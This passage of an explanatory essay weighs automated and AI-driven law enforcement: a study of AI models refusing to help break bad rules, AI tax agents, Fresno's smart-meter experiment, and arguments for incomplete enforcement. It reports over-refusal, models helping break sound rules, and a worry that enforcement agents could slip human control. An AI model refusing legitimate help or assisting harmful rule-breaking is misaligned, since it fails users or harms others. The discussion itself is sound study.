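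The models differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini, in its lowest-scoring configuration, helped with 7.7% of the requests to break bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58.0%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests to break sound rules, so it was largely just more permissive. No model often helped break bad rules while rarely helping break sound ones.

"Blind" may be too strong a word for many of these refusals. The judging model classified about 70% of the answers that did not help as mentioning some separate harm, such as physical danger or legal exposure, though Pattison and colleagues think that figure is too high. The test also excluded users who wanted to challenge a rule through a complaint or a lawyer. An assistant that answered a request for evasion by explaining how to appeal would count as deflecting, even if an appeal was the better course. Suggesting an appeal is reasonable for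 a tenant with access to a functioning court, but it does little for the censored journalist.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) write in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that "Most lawbreaking is not civil disobedience against unjust statutes but self-interested defection", and list fraud, theft and bribery among their examples. They want lawfulness to be a fixed constraint on AI systems, even where local custom is more relaxed. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. An AI assistant that adapted to that custom would help keep it going.

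Kazeev and Phan don't count how often people break laws for each motive, but their claim is plausible, and it affects how to interpret the test results. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests for help breaking a rule concern a bad rule. At the average rates in *Blind Refusal*, models would help two or three of those 10 users and about four of the other 90. Grok 4 would help about six of the 10 and 30 of the 90. When deserving cases are rare, a more permissive assistant mostly helps the wrong people, and the only real improvement is to get better at distinguishing the deserving cases from the rest.

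Kazeev and Phan don't defend refusing by default either. They describe refusal as a fallback for when an assistant has no lawful and honest way to solve the user's problem. They use "the rule of law" to mean predictable rules that bind citizens and the state alike, without "blind obedience to every statute". They say less about how an assistant should recognise a statute that doesn't deserve obedience.

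*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* leaves much of that question open. It states firmly that a well-designed system would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Its harder examples are tax laws. One hurts most of the population, but nobody has challenged its legality. Another mainly hurts a minority that lacks the voting power to change it. If AI systems chose which of these laws to follow, they would have the discretion that critics distrust in officials, and the law might no longer apply equally to everyone. The paper suggests international human rights as one possible standard, which would settle the slavery case more easily than the tax cases.

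### How refusing help differs from preventing the act

An assistant's refusal has none of the three features of an impossibility structure. The company usually decides what its model will refuse, without a government mandate. The user can still do the act alone. The restriction also isn't the same for everyone, because another model may agree to help, and skilled people can retrain a model whose weights they have downloaded. Refusal is closer to a steering lock, which Rich classes as making car theft harder but not impossible.

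The difference shrinks as people come to depend on assistants. Pattison and colleagues point out that advice on getting around bad rules has traditionally built up in public forums. If people take their questions to chatbots instead, the forums stop growing, and a user who is refused has fewer other places to find that advice.

An AI system's refusal to help break the law is harder to get around when the system does the work itself. Suppose a homeowner rents out a house for 17 days and would rather not report the income. If a chatbot declines to explain how to leave it out, the homeowner can still leave it out. An AI agent that prepares the return can insist on including the rent, but the homeowner can dismiss the agent and fill in the form by hand. If the tax agency accepted returns only from approved agents, and every approved agent insisted on including income it knew about, the homeowner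 would have to hide the rental from the agent as well. That would be very difficult if the agent had access to the homeowner's bank account and bookings, and its refusal would then make the violation almost impossible.

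## What incomplete enforcement protects, and the case against it

Tax software that makes a homeowner report 17 days of rent takes away a chance to cheat, which few people would call a loss of liberty. Defenders of incomplete enforcement have stronger examples, including laws that nobody meant to apply in full, protests against segregation, and bans on sexual conduct and drugs that much of the public later rejected.

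### Laws written with leniency in mind

The privacy software developer Moxie Marlinspike (2013), in *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, cites estimates that US federal criminal law runs to about 27,000 pages and incorporates nearly 10,000 administrative regulations. One provision makes it a crime to possess a lobster under a certain size, even one from a grocery store. That law does little harm while nobody checks for violations, but Marlinspike argues that a government with access to every email and phone call could almost certainly find that anyone had broken some law.

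Some laws are tolerable only because people break them. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland interstate where a driver who obeyed the posted limit of 55 mph would risk being hit from behind. Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy" because the strict text satisfies activists. Gilbert describes the same tactic, in which lawmakers get the conduct they want by writing laws that demand more.

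Mulligan would limit enforcement technology because legislation is always imperfect, and officials with discretion can correct a bad rule in a particular case. Machines are therefore safest enforcing laws that are precise and widely accepted, while people should keep enforcing those that are vague, disputed or deliberately too strict. This test is harder to apply than it looks, because even a law as precise as the speed limit on Van Doren's interstate would fail it.

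Custers adds that enforcement should be proportionate. Fining someone who jaywalks at night on an empty street does nothing for safety. Supporters of a statewide ban on traffic cameras in Iowa went further and argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation.

Marlinspike's main fear is that if everyone breaks some obscure law and the state sees everything, officials can punish anyone they like. This danger is greatest when machines detect nearly everything but people still choose whom to charge, because under complete enforcement officials would have to punish their friends as well.

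Police already use their discretion unevenly. After a police officer killed the teenager Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the US Department of Justice found that the city's police had enforced jaywalking and similar rules disproportionately against Black residents. The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas notes in the *Washington University Law Review* that Jacksonville, Minneapolis and Seattle have similar records.

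Elizabeth Joh proposed removing the officer's choice. In 2007, Joh predicted roads that would report violations automatically and computers that would issue tickets without human discretion, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Cameras now do much of this work in some places. In 2013, Washington, DC, issued more than 580,000 tickets through automated speed enforcement, while its police officers wrote roughly 80,000, according to *Speeding Into the Future*. In Vice's *We Don't Need Cops to Enforce Traffic Laws*, the historian Sarah Seo says that people who object to traffic cameras want to be able to argue their way out of a ticket. Seo had never come across a minority group arguing against cameras.

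Thomas doubts that enforcing everything would make the law fairer. Senior executives can hide behind a corporate structure, and good lawyers can delay a case for years. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, stayed out of jail for almost five years after her indictment, while poorer defendants who can't pay bail sometimes plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. If software read company emails as readily as licence plates, executives would find it harder to hide, but their lawyers could still delay cases. A $200 fine would also still hurt a poor driver more than a rich one.

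Bias is a good reason to take discretion away from officers at traffic stops, but a weaker reason to abolish leniency, because a written rule can give every driver the same tolerance.

### Protest when the act is blocked

Rosa Parks's arrest in Montgomery in 1955 set off a bus boycott that lasted more than a year. A camera that reported her at once would have changed little, since the driver called the police anyway. Calo instead imagines a bus where Parks never gets to the front. If the front seats had unlocked only for white passengers, she could not have defied the rule by sitting there, and the police would have had no reason to make the arrest that her supporters rallied around.

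Preventing one act of protest leaves others available, so a few technical controls would not end civil disobedience. Nobody had to sit in a forbidden seat to boycott segregated buses, and if the government had deducted Thoreau's tax from his pay, he could still have blocked the door of the tax office. But civil disobedience becomes harder as more laws are enforced this way, and a protest loses some of its force when people can't break the unjust law itself.

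People can still break a law when punishment is certain, but that certainty may defeat a mass movement. In a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013), a reader points out that the Southern segregation laws were well enforced, and that few Black Americans dared to break them until the civil rights movement did so en masse. The reader thinks enforcement eventually runs out of money. Automation would largely remove that limit. Ten thousand protesters can fill a city's jails, but a computer could take 10,000 fines from their bank accounts overnight. Kolt warns that AI agents could police online conversation, where a movement might do much of its organising.

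Defenders of complete enforcement can answer that democracies have elections, courts and a free press, but this answer is weakest where people most need to protest. Under apartheid in South Africa, as Custers notes, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules. The people who suffer under such laws often get a say in changing them only after some disobedience.

### Does reform need secret lawbreaking?

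Schneier's post quotes Marlinspike's essay on how laws change. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had made homosexuality effectively illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana when Marlinspike wrote the essay. Marlinspike asks how voters could have decided on these changes if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, so that nobody had used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship. In Marlinspike's view, free speech would not have been enough, because experience shapes what people want in a way that talk cannot.

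Schneier later made the argument himself in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018). He describes marijuana use as starting with private experiments, growing into a counterculture and only then becoming a political movement. He says arresting the first smokers would have stopped this at the start, though he admits the real story is more complicated. Thomas similarly writes that when the police enforced sodomy laws less strictly, gay couples could live together more openly, and their neighbours got used to them.

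Custers makes the argument by analogy with evolution. Mutations give a species variation, and natural selection keeps the variants that suit the environment. In a legal system, violations and lenient decisions supply the variation, and legislators and courts select from it. A system without violations would have less to select from as society changed, and would gradually lose public support. Custers concedes that most deviations from the law, like most mutations, are not beneficial, and does not claim that anyone has a right to break the law.

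The analogy fails where violations stay secret, because lawmakers can't select a practice they don't know about. Custers's example is blasphemy law, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. This required officials to tolerate blasphemy, but it didn't require anyone to blaspheme undetected. Complete detection would give lawmakers better information about how many people break a law, while complete prevention would give them none. The analogy is therefore a stronger argument against complete prevention than against complete detection.

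Marlinspike's examples also support his argument less than they seem to. Same-sex relationships had been legal in Minnesota for 12 years by the time the state legalised same-sex marriage, so voters could draw on experience of lawful relationships. Undetected violations are more relevant to the earlier end of the sodomy laws.

There were other ways to learn about marijuana. One of Schneier's readers suggests trying changes somewhere else first. A state can watch what happens after its neighbour legalises a drug, or it could license a trial. Another reader replies that people must be able to leave one place and enter the other. The bigger difficulty is that some place has to go first, and if every government enforced the same ban completely, nobody could learn from a neighbour.

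The view that debate would have been enough is harder to defend for sodomy laws. A gay person who argued publicly for repeal risked exposure, and a pilot scheme for relationships would be absurd. Secrecy also let people have relationships that the law should never have forbidden, whether or not anyone learned from them. But secrecy also protects violent husbands, so a defense of incomplete enforcement based on secrecy needs a way to distinguish these cases.

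### Would universal enforcement get bad laws repealed?

The opposing theory is that incomplete enforcement allows bad laws to survive. Another of Schneier's readers points out that drivers tolerate absurdly low speed limits because they can ignore them, and would push for better limits if every violation brought a ticket. Richard Re's *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* cites several legal scholars who agree. Jane Bambauer argues that legislators would revisit an irrational law if a senator's daughter were as likely to get caught as anyone else. Eugene Volokh wrote in 2002 that if cameras made everyone drive too slowly, "City Hall will react", though he expected improvement usually, not always.

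Tokson's work on near-total enforcement examines the political effects of targeting everyone instead of a narrow set of politically disadvantaged suspects, according to its abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Voters who accept harsh drug raids in other neighbourhoods may reconsider when police raid their own.

Re uses fiction to test the theory. A programmer who helped build the Watcher, an imaginary machine that reports almost every crime, looks back in 2031 on its first five years. He had expected it to bring decriminalisation. On its first day it reports far more offenders than the police could arrest, and people protest against harsh laws. But the machine also publishes offenders' names, and people publicly known as criminals lobby less effectively. Rich offenders ask prosecutors for mercy instead of campaigning for repeal. Parents and employers like knowing who uses drugs. Then crime falls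 because people expect to be caught, and the state has the resources to punish the remaining offenders. The campaign against the drug laws fades, and most penalties stay as harsh as before.

A story can't show that this would happen, but it identifies a weakness in the theory. Repeal needs people who are willing to say that the law hurts them, and stigma or successful deterrence can silence them. Mulligan, whom Re cites, makes the related point that politicians may change very unpopular laws but leave controversial ones alone for fear of losing popularity.

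### Fresno's water meters

*Man versus Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment that tested near-perfect detection on voters in Fresno, California, working with the city on its outdoor watering limits. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households apparently broke the rules at least once, and inspectors known as "water cops" penalised 0.4% of violations.

From July to September 2018, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households either to the usual inspections or to automated enforcement through their smart meters, which detected every violation. They also varied the size of the fines and, in the automated group, how much water could be used before the system presumed the household was watering outdoors.

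Automation raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17%, and summer water use by about 3%. Three months of automated enforcement across the whole city would have achieved a fifth of the annual household savings that California's governor requested during a later drought.

The number of households calling the utility rose by 654%, and calls that disputed or complained about enforcement rose by 1,102%. The city suspended fines and weakened the conservation rules. It finally adopted new rules that essentially outlawed automated enforcement, and went back to water cops.

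Volokh was right that City Hall would react, but the watering rules that angered residents were useful because they protected a shared supply during droughts. The city weakened the rules and also got rid of the machine that enforced them. Universal enforcement may improve the law, but it may also destroy useful laws or lead back to incomplete enforcement. The Appeal's *Key Challenges for Automated Traffic Enforcement* reports that many communities are also retreating from traffic cameras after a backlash.

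Lower fines did not reduce complaints in Fresno at the amounts the researchers tried, although in theory a legislature can offset better detection by cutting the penalty. Wealthy households and heavy water users complained most, even though the percentage of water saved was about the same across incomes.

A backlash came easily in Fresno because watering a lawn carries little stigma and the rules affected homeowners all over the city. A sodomy law mainly threatens a small group whose members risk disgrace by complaining. Universal enforcement would probably create strong pressure against the watering rule and much less against the sodomy law, even though the sodomy law needed repeal more.

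### Who controls the machine

The theory also assumes that enforcement reaches everyone. Kolt worries that companies that build enforcement agents could direct them to ignore violations that help their business, and that authoritarian governments could use them against dissidents. If humans lost control of the agents, they might enforce the law in ways nobody had planned. In the first two cases, the technology could detect every violation and powerful people, or a senator's daughter, could still escape enforcement.

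Re's fictional government has safeguards against this. The Watcher publishes most of its findings within 72 hours, reports crimes by police officers, and treats tampering with itself as a crime. Publication would help voters notice if officials were letting their allies off, but it also creates the public list of offenders that makes reform harder in the story.

Günther thinks personalised rules would also threaten democratic reform. AI could replace a general speed limit with a separate one for each driver, such as 51.2 mph for someone with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. Only the state would know everyone's limits. Fresno's residents could complain together because they shared a rule, but drivers with individual limits could not easily tell whether the state was treating them unfairly.

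Günther's fear that people will lose the ability to judge rules is also a fear for democracy, because citizens of a democracy should be authors of the law as well as subject to it. He treats this loss as a matter of degree. The Fresno residents could still object, but they had seen the fines arrive. A tap that shut itself off might have annoyed them just as much, but they could not have judged a control they never noticed.

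### Two legal remedies

Thomas proposes that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws maximally, even when it has the resources, though stronger reasons can override this duty. Thomas argues that maximal enforcement wastes money, oppresses people, slows moral progress, treats citizens as would-be criminals, and can crowd out better reasons than fear for obeying the law. Automation weakens the argument about money, but the others remain.

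To address the objection that the real trouble is too many laws, Thomas compares two imaginary societies. Core City has only a few basic laws, against acts such as murder and robbery, and enforces them as fully as possible. Broad Society has many overlapping laws and enforces them with restraint. Thomas prefers Broad Society, partly because a specific law against domestic violence condemns a betrayal of trust that a general assault law does not address. If prosecutors had to bring every charge that applied, each case would involve many charges, though courts could solve that problem by merging them. But Broad Society also leaves many people open to punishment whenever an official chooses, as in Ferguson, which is why Thomas calls underenforcement a "double-edged sword".

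The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches don't stop the use of a device that reports only contraband. Fallon (2024), in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, therefore argues that the amendment should protect some lawbreaking itself, because law and morals need a little of it to evolve. Fallon calls this approach "substantive criminal procedure".

Somebody would have to decide which violations to protect. Thomas leaves open how the state would put its duty into practice. Without further rules, police and prosecutors would decide, much as they do now. Under Fallon's approach, judges would presumably decide, as they do in Re's story. The Supreme Court there hears a case about a federal regulation that makes it a misdemeanour to claim a health tax deduction without eating enough vegetables. It rules that the Watcher may enforce only laws that serve a substantial government interest.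 In practice, five justices can stop the Watcher from enforcing any law they find silly or invasive, and nobody can predict the next ruling.

Judges would easily protect people who broke a law requiring them to eat vegetables, but they might not have protected gay couples from sodomy laws. The real Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in 1986 and reversed itself only in 2003. A legislature would probably do no better, because a majority that still supports a ban has little reason to protect the people who break it. In Re's story, some people suggest having the machine detect only one crime in three, so that no one has to choose which lawbreakers to protect. The narrator asks how anyone would explain such random enforcement to victims.

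Protecting a place, such as the home, from automated detection would avoid some of this guesswork. Such a rule would have sheltered both sodomy and marijuana use there without anyone having to predict which bans would later be lifted. It would also have sheltered domestic violence, so police would still need a way to enter when someone called for help.
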